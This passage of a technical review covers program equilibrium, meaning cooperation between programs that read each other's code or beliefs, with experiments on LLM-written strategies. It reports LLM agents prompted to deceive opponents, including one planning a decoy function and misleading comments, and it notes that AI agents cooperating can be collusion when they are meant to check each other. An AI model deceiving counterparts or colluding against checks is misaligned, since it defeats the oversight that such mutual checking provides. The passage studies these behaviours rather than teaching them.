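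In that model, the chance of detection is just a belief that Row holds. Duclaux and colleagues instead specify what each program learns about the other. In their model, a program receives a belief that assigns a probability to every program the opponent might have submitted. This belief depends on the opponent's actual program. With full transparency, it assigns probability 1 to that program, and with no transparency, it is the same whatever the opponent submits.

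The programs act on these beliefs using a "caution" level between 0 and 1. Each program adds up the probabilities of the possible opponents it would cooperate with if it were certain of facing them, and cooperates if the total is at least the caution level. For example, suppose the belief assigns probability 0.7 to DupocBot, 0.15 to CooperateBot and 0.15 to DefectBot. DupocBot, which searches for a short proof that its opponent cooperates, would cooperate with the first two. Their probabilities total 0.85, so DupocBot cooperates at a caution level of 0.8.

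If the opponent is actually DefectBot, DupocBot's player gets the sucker's payoff. DupocBot is unexploitable only with full transparency, because otherwise it may prove something true about a program it is not facing.

### Deviations that the opponent cannot see

Some information about the opponent may be of no use at all. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if the player can always change what their program does without changing what the opponent's program learns. More exactly, for any program π that the player might submit, any belief μ that it might receive and any action x, there must be a program ρ with two properties:

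1. The opponent's program receives the same belief whether the player submits π or ρ.
2. ρ outputs x when it receives μ.

If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria in which neither player randomises are exactly the base game's equilibria without randomisation. To prove this, suppose π₁ and π₂ are in equilibrium and output the actions a₁ and a₂.

1. Let μ be the belief that π₁ receives, and let x be player 1's best reply to a₂ in the base game.
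2. By assumption, some program ρ outputs x on μ and looks the same as π₁ to player 2's program.
3. If player 1 switches to ρ, player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still outputs a₂. Player 1 now gets u₁(x, a₂).
4. Since π₁ and π₂ are in equilibrium, this is no more than u₁(a₁, a₂). But x is a best reply to a₂, so a₁ must be one too.
5. The same argument shows that a₂ is a best reply to a₁. The two actions are therefore an equilibrium of the base game.

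Conversely, two constant programs can reproduce any such equilibrium of the base game, because their outputs don't depend on the information they receive about each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium outcome is therefore mutual defection.

The theorem applies even if each program receives a lot of information about the other, as long as none of it reliably indicates how the opponent will act. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a player who can observe the opponent's program only on certain test inputs. The opponent can submit a program that cooperates on those inputs and defects on all others. Testing deters this only if the program cannot distinguish a test from the real game. Under full transparency, a player cannot deviate undetected, because any change to a program changes what the opponent learns.

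### Eight programs with full transparency

The theorem does not establish how much transparency cooperation requires when some deviations are detectable. Duclaux and colleagues studied this in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. One of their concerns is that cooperation between AI agents may be unwanted collusion, for instance when the agents are supposed to check each other's work.

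Players choose from eight programs. Four of them are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a short proof that the opponent defects. The other four run the opponent against simpler programs:

- **TitForTatBot** does whatever the opponent does against CooperateBot.
- **DBot** does the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot.
- **OBot** cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
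- **EBot** defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with MirrorBot, a program that copies what its opponent does against it.

With full transparency, the equilibria, including those in which players choose programs at random, fall into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate and get 2 each. In the second, both always defect and get 0. The third is a single equilibrium in which each player submits CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with probability 1/3 and EBot with probability 1/6. EBot exploits CooperateBot, OBot exploits EBot, and CooperateBot does better against OBot than OBot does against itself. Both players cooperate with probability 11/18, and each has an expected payoff of 1.5.

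In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DupocBot with probability at least 1/9 and may also mix in CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. These three programs always cooperate with one another, but DupocBot is needed because other programs can exploit CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. DefectBot gets 3 against CooperateBot, so if CooperateBot's probability exceeded 2/3, DefectBot would average more than the 2 earned from mutual cooperation. OBot similarly exploits TitForTatBot but gets 0 against DupocBot.

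To see which equilibria might arise in practice, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of programs that meet at random. Each program's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its average payoff minus the population's average. The simulations started from 1,000 randomly chosen mixtures of the eight programs, and all 1,000 reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection was also an equilibrium. CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot all survived in 955 of them.

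### How much transparency cooperation requires

To model partial transparency, Duclaux and colleagues constructed beliefs that favour programs similar to the opponent's. A candidate program at distance d from the opponent's actual program has probability proportional to e^(−d/s), so a larger s spreads the belief more widely. They measured distance in two ways. The behavioural distance is the number of the eight programs that the candidate and the opponent's program treat differently. The syntactic distance is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, divided by the length of the longer one.

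To compare the two, they calculated the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that disappears, on average, when one sees a single candidate drawn at random from the belief. This fraction, the transparency level, runs from 0 to 1. Eight equally likely programs give three bits of uncertainty, so a level of 0.48 means that 1.44 bits disappear.

At each caution level, full cooperation is an equilibrium only from a certain transparency level upwards.

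| Caution | Lowest transparency for full cooperation, behavioural distance | Lowest transparency for full cooperation, syntactic distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Full cooperation becomes possible abruptly as transparency rises. With a caution level of 0.8 and the behavioural distance, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation is also an equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycle between programs and cooperate about a fifth of the time.

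The outcomes of the individual matches explain the jump at 0.48. When DupocBot plays TitForTatBot at a transparency of about 0.54, it assigns a probability of 70.7 per cent to TitForTatBot, 9.6 per cent to DupocBot and 3.5 per cent to CooperateBot. DupocBot would cooperate with all three, and their total of 83.8 per cent is above the caution level of 80 per cent, so it cooperates. At a transparency of 0.44, the total is only 78 per cent, so DupocBot defects while TitForTatBot still cooperates. A player can therefore exploit TitForTatBot by submitting DupocBot. The total passes 80 per cent at a transparency of about 0.47, and just above that level two players who submit TitForTatBot are in equilibrium. DupocBot still defects against its own copy there, so full cooperation first becomes possible through TitForTatBot. Near full transparency, OBot can exploit TitForTatBot, but DupocBot then cooperates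 with its own copy.

The thresholds depend on how the programs use their beliefs as well as on how informative those beliefs are. A program's distance from itself is zero, so the opponent's actual program always has the highest probability. A program that considered only the most likely candidate would therefore correctly identify which of the eight it faced at any transparency above zero. A caution level of 1 requires full transparency because the beliefs give every candidate some probability at any lower transparency, and only CooperateBot would cooperate with all eight.

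### Other libraries and undecided matches

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis of full transparency with libraries of seven, ten and twelve programs. Each library has three groups of equilibria, with the same rates of cooperation as before. All simulated populations reached full cooperation with seven and twelve programs, and 97.5 per cent did with ten. The ten-program library adds two "troll" programs, one of which defects only against DupocBot and cooperates even with DefectBot. This gives DefectBot an advantage over DupocBot, and some populations remained close to full defection for a long time. The thresholds for partial transparency come only from the eight-program library.

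Two matches among the eight programs, DupocBot against DBot and DupocBot against EBot, are undecided because nobody knows whether the proof DupocBot needs fits within its length limit. The results above assume that it does not. If it does, both matches end in mutual cooperation. With full transparency, there are then five groups of equilibria instead of three, and 959 of 1,000 simulated populations reach full cooperation. The other 41 are still defecting when the simulation ends.

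This assumption matters more when transparency is partial. If the proofs fit, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, fully cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, disappear as transparency increases, and then return.

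## Programs written by people, by language models and by learning

Theorists usually study programs whose behaviour they can prove things about, but in 2013 Alex Mennen ran a tournament for programs written by readers of LessWrong, an online forum. Each of the 21 entrants submitted a function in the programming language Scheme. The function received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D. Each program played every other program once. A program that crashed or ran out of time was scored as if it had cooperated, but its opponent was scored as if it had faced a defector. The scores fit payoffs of T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0.

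*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports that the top three programs ignored the opponent's code and acted at random. The winner, by Margaret Sy, defected with probability 0.8. It defected in 19 of its 20 matches, and ten of those 19 opponents cooperated. A program like this defects that often only about 7 per cent of the time. When a reader later ran the tournament another 100 times, Sy's program, which had originally scored 39 points, averaged 34.95 and came third. Three programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28 in the original tournament, but their averages in the reruns were within 0.1 of one another, so much of the original ranking was luck.

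Random programs also had a real advantage against the several entrants that simulated their opponents, because a random program may cooperate in the simulation and defect in the match. The two programs that came out ahead in the reruns almost always defected. One of them, by an entrant called selbram, was meant to mimic its opponent after an extra check on how the opponent handled copied code, but it never cooperated in the original tournament. At least one opponent cooperated with selbram's program because its text contained the word "quine". Oesterheld remembered a tournament in which a program won by containing the right words and defecting anyway. If this was that tournament, his description fits selbram's program better than it fits the winner.

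The other, by Quinn, cooperated with the three programs that always cooperated and waited nine seconds before defecting against everyone else. An opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time and get 0 instead of 1, while Quinn would lose no points. Under Mennen's rule for programs that fail to halt, nobody gained in a single match by causing a failure, but in a tournament a player also gains when a rival loses a point. Another entrant's program failed by mistake, crashing whenever it simulated an opponent that ran code of its own.

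Entrants had also discussed how programs could recognise partners. In *prisoners dilemma with visible source code*, the thread about the rules, one reader suggested that everyone start their program with the same 117 characters, which would make it cooperate with any other program that started with them. This test is looser than CliqueBot's, but it is safe only if nothing later in a program can change what the opening does.

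### Predicting what a program will do

Language models can read code that was not written to be easy to analyze. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well they do this. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public Python library and asked twelve models whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They ran the strategies to find the correct answers.

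The researchers also removed comments and disguised class names to stop the models from relying on names such as "Tit for Tat", and in a third version they scrambled nearly all the names in the code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models. All but o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length by default, were told to think step by step.

| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | All names scrambled |
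|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

Reasoning before answering raised Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40.2 per cent, which is worse than tossing a coin, to 79.7 per cent.

The models did worse on the 85 strategies that use random numbers. Some questions about these strategies have no reliable answer. For example, a strategy with a 5 per cent chance of defecting in each round gets through ten rounds without defecting about 60 per cent of the time.

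The best models can thus read ordinary strategic code fairly well, but program equilibrium involves a harder task. The strategies tested respond only to earlier moves, so the models never had to predict a program that was itself reading another program. Errors also compound when two players must judge each other. If two willing cooperators each misjudged the other 12 per cent of the time, independently, both would cooperate in only 77 per cent of their matches. A FairBot with a sound proof system may fail to recognise a cooperator, but it never mistakes a defector for one.

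### Programs that language models wrote

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents write programs to play against each other. All the agents ran on Kimi K2, an open-weight model. The programs played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with the running payoffs, and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid that always holds one red and one blue coin. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2.

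Each agent had one of three goals:

- A **payoff maximiser** had to maximise its own score.
- A **cooperative** agent had to do the same as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming its opponent, though it could defend itself.
- A **deceptive** agent had to maximise its score and could mislead its opponent, including through the way it wrote its code.

In each "meta-round", an agent described a strategy in words and then turned it into a Python program. When writing, it could see the opponent's program from the previous meta-round and the results so far. The finished program also received the opponent's current code as input. The researchers ran each pairing ten times, for ten meta-rounds each time.

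They measured how complex the programs were and traced whether the opponent's code influenced what each program did. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each new program with the opponent's previous one and classified it as independent, an imitation, a defence, an attempt at exploitation, or a feint.

The agents' programs largely matched their goals. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences and sometimes copied their opponents. Deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. All three types generally did best against cooperative agents, whom the other two exploited to a moderate degree, but deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents in either game. A language model judged the programs' purposes, partly from their authors' own descriptions, so the classifications are less certain than the payoffs.

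The programs used the opponent's code most in the first meta-round and much less afterwards. GPT-4o classed only 9.9 per cent of the later programs as independent, so the agents were still reacting to each other, but they did so by rewriting their programs between matches. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which need only the history of moves.

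This weakens the connection with program equilibrium. Unlike players in a program game, these agents could revise their programs nine times, and each match had ten rounds, so they could punish a defection in the next round or meta-round without reading any code. The study also had no comparison group of agents who could not see each other's programs. *RevengeBench* (2026) sets out a comparison of this kind, in which a language model revises its program against a fixed opponent, given the opponent's code, a reconstruction of it, or neither. But the model can only exploit or accommodate a fixed opponent, which cannot learn to cooperate in return.

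### A program that tries to look ahead

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner print one program in full. A deceptive agent wrote it for the ninth meta-round of a Coin Game against a payoff maximiser. The agent, playing blue, had concluded from the previous code that red was predictable and usually went for the red coin. It planned to work out red's next move and choose the best reply. In outline, the program does this:

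1. For each of its four possible moves, predict where red will go.
2. Add 2 points if the move reaches the red coin and 1 if it reaches the blue coin.
3. Subtract 2 points if red is about to reach the blue coin and 1 if red is about to reach the red coin.
4. Make the move with the highest total.

Suppose blue is in the centre of the 3 × 3 grid, with the red coin above it and the blue coin to its right. Red is in the bottom right corner, just below the blue coin. The program predicts that red will take the blue coin and scores its own moves as follows.

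| Blue's move | Coin reached | Points added | Points subtracted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | red | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Right | blue | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Down | none | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Left | none | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Blue therefore moves up and takes the red coin. It gains 1 point, as it would from the blue coin, but red loses 2 points.

The program's prediction of red's move has no effect on its decision, although Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe this as looking one move ahead. The program computes red's move without using blue's new position, so it subtracts the same number from all four totals. It would make the same choices if it took the red coin when that was one step away, otherwise took the blue coin if that was one step away, and otherwise made the first move on its list. The prediction also seems to be wrong. The program passes the two coins to its model of red in the wrong order, so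 on a grid this small it always predicts that red will chase the blue coin, whereas the agent's own analysis had red going for the red one.

Most of the planned deception is missing too. The agent had asked for a decoy function and misleading comments, but the finished program contains neither. The program also receives the opponent's current code but never reads it, so in program-game terms it is a constant program. A reader who trusted the agent's description would have misjudged what the code does, which is an argument for letting programs read each other's code rather than their authors' descriptions of it.

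### Did the agents reach an equilibrium?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner write that their agents reach "approximate program equilibria". They base this on the same kind of simulated evolution that Duclaux and colleagues used, with a population made up of the three types of agent. (The formula they print lacks a pair of brackets, but their description is the standard one.)

In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over the population from every starting mixture. The Prisoner's Dilemma had two stable outcomes, one with only cooperative agents and one with only deceptive ones, and the starting mixture determined which type survived. The researchers suggest that cooperation lasts in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit for tat is easy to program, while cooperation on the Coin Game's grid is harder.

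These results show which of three prompts does best against the other two. In a program equilibrium, no player can do better by switching to another program, so tit for tat is not an equilibrium when the match has a known length. Two tit-for-tat programs earn 30 points each over ten rounds, but a player who cooperates with tit for tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth gets 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. Reading the code could prevent this, because a program could detect the planned defection and defect from the first round, but the agents had largely stopped writing programs that did so. Duclaux and colleagues could check every deviation because their players had a fixed library of eight programs, whereas the number of possible deviations in Python is unlimited.

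In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with *similar* programs, using tools such as keyword searches. Two agents wrote their programs independently, and the programs then played 20 rounds. Over ten matches, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

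Cooperating only with exact copies would almost certainly have failed here, because the programs were written separately. But the instructions also recommended tit for tat, or cooperating in the first round, as a fallback when the comparison was inconclusive. That advice may explain the cooperation as much as any similarity between the programs does. All the programs had the same purpose, so the experiment did not test whether a defector could imitate the right keywords.

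### Later experiments with language models

The models in these experiments are no longer among the leading ones, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiments with newer models. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) worked on the same idea independently in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, also with o4-mini. Their players take turns, and on each turn the model reads the opponent's code, writes a reply, then improves the reply using test results and error messages.

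The players quickly found the best outcome in three simple games, but both players always receive the same payoff in these games, so neither has an incentive to defect. In a harder task, collecting food on a grid, performance was unstable and fell in the later stages. The finished programs do not read each other, because the language model reads the programs beforehand. The method can therefore find a good reply to a given program, but it does not by itself produce a program that punishes deviations.

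*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) used newer models, and its players write their strategies in plain English instead of code. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and can either split them equally or keep them all. The dictator's strategy may depend on the other player's text. Every strategy plays both roles against every other. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both texts and decides what the dictator's strategy requires.

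In Glass, an amount v is worth ln(1 + v), so 30 units are worth 3.43 and 60 are worth 4.11. A dictator who takes all 60 units instead of 30 therefore gains 0.68, while the other player loses 3.43. Mirror, which shares if and only if the other player would share with Mirror, had the highest total of the nine strategies, and the strategy that always takes had the lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol matched Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 matched Opus 4.6 on 78.

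Mirror is the old promise "I do what you do", so when it meets its own copy, mutual sharing and mutual taking both satisfy the rule. In Glass's game, the language model acting as judge always gives an answer, so halting is no longer a problem. In this case the answer was to share. Glass points out that this choice comes from the judge and not from the strategy. A more pessimistic judge could return mutual taking from the same text.

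The players therefore depend on a shared interpreter, as players in an ordinary program game depend on the computer that runs their code. They must also write strategies that the interpreter will not misread. A player loses 3.43 each time it is mistaken for a taker, about five times as much as it loses by sharing with someone by mistake. Everyone taking is still an equilibrium, as mutual defection is in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

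### Strategies that depend on the opponent's parameters

Source code and English are readable, but most learning systems store their behaviour as long lists of numbers, called parameters. Lin and colleagues give two reasons why one neural network cannot simply take another's parameters as input. First, each network would have to be large enough to process the other, so both would have to keep growing. Second, many different lists can produce the same behaviour, for instance when two interchangeable parts of a network swap places.

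Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, avoid both problems by studying a much simpler case. Each player chooses a parameter, and a fixed formula turns both parameters into the players' probabilities of cooperating. In their main model, player i chooses a number θᵢ between −5 and 5 and cooperates with probability

pᵢ = σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θⱼ is the opponent's number. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0. The coupling γ determines how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the opponent's number, and when γ is zero it does not respond at all. No program has to run or analyse another, so halting is not a problem.

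Todorov and colleagues prove that such a game always has an equilibrium if players may choose their parameters at random. This follows from a theorem by Glicksberg, which requires only that each player's possible parameters form a closed and bounded set and that payoffs change continuously with the parameters. An equilibrium without randomisation exists if these sets are also convex and each player's payoff, as a function of their own parameters, never falls and then rises again. Neither result shows that the equilibrium is cooperative.

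Whether players learn to cooperate depends on the coupling. Suppose both numbers are zero, so that each player cooperates half the time, and player 1 raises θ₁ by a small amount h. Player 1's probability of cooperating rises by h/4, and player 2's rises by γh/4. With the running payoffs, each unit of player 1's own cooperation costs player 1 1.5 on average, and each unit of player 2's cooperation is worth 3.5. The total change in player 1's payoff is about

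(h/4)(3.5γ − 1.5),

which is positive if γ exceeds 3/7. In general, the threshold is (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S).

In the experiments, both players repeatedly adjusted their parameters in whichever direction raised their own payoff. Todorov and colleagues tried 100 values of γ, with 20 starting points for each, and the change from defection to cooperation occurred near the predicted value of γ. They found the same agreement in three other games.

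Players that learn to cooperate are not necessarily in equilibrium, because the threshold concerns only small changes near the midpoint. At γ = 0.7, which is well above 3/7, two players with parameters of 5 cooperate almost always and get about 3 each. If player 1 switches to −4.75, it cooperates only 22 per cent of the time, but player 2 still cooperates 84 per cent of the time, and player 1's payoff rises to about 3.96. At γ = 1.5, no such switch raises a player's payoff, and two players with parameters of 5 are in equilibrium.

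When the coupling is this strong, each player's number affects the opponent's behaviour more than their own. Suppose γ is 1.5, player 1 chooses 5 and player 2 chooses −5, the available number that most favours defection. Player 2 then cooperates 92 per cent of the time and player 1 only 8 per cent, so player 2's expected payoff is about 0.31, below the minimax value of 1. Players cannot decline to commit, as they can in Kalai and colleagues' model, because the formula makes them respond to each other. Cooperation in this model therefore depends on the assumption that someone has already imposed the coupling.

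Todorov and colleagues partly relaxed this assumption by letting the players learn the formula as well as their numbers. They replaced θᵢ + γθⱼ with αθᵢ + βθⱼ plus the output of a small neural network designed so that it cannot affect the incentives at the midpoint. The ratio β/α then replaces γ in the threshold. The players kept cooperating when learning began with a ratio of 1.5, but they did not reliably learn to cooperate when α and β both began at zero.

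The reason is much the same as for the networks that failed to learn similarity-based cooperation from random starting points. An opponent whose β is zero does not respond to the player's parameter, so the player has the same incentive to defect as in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.
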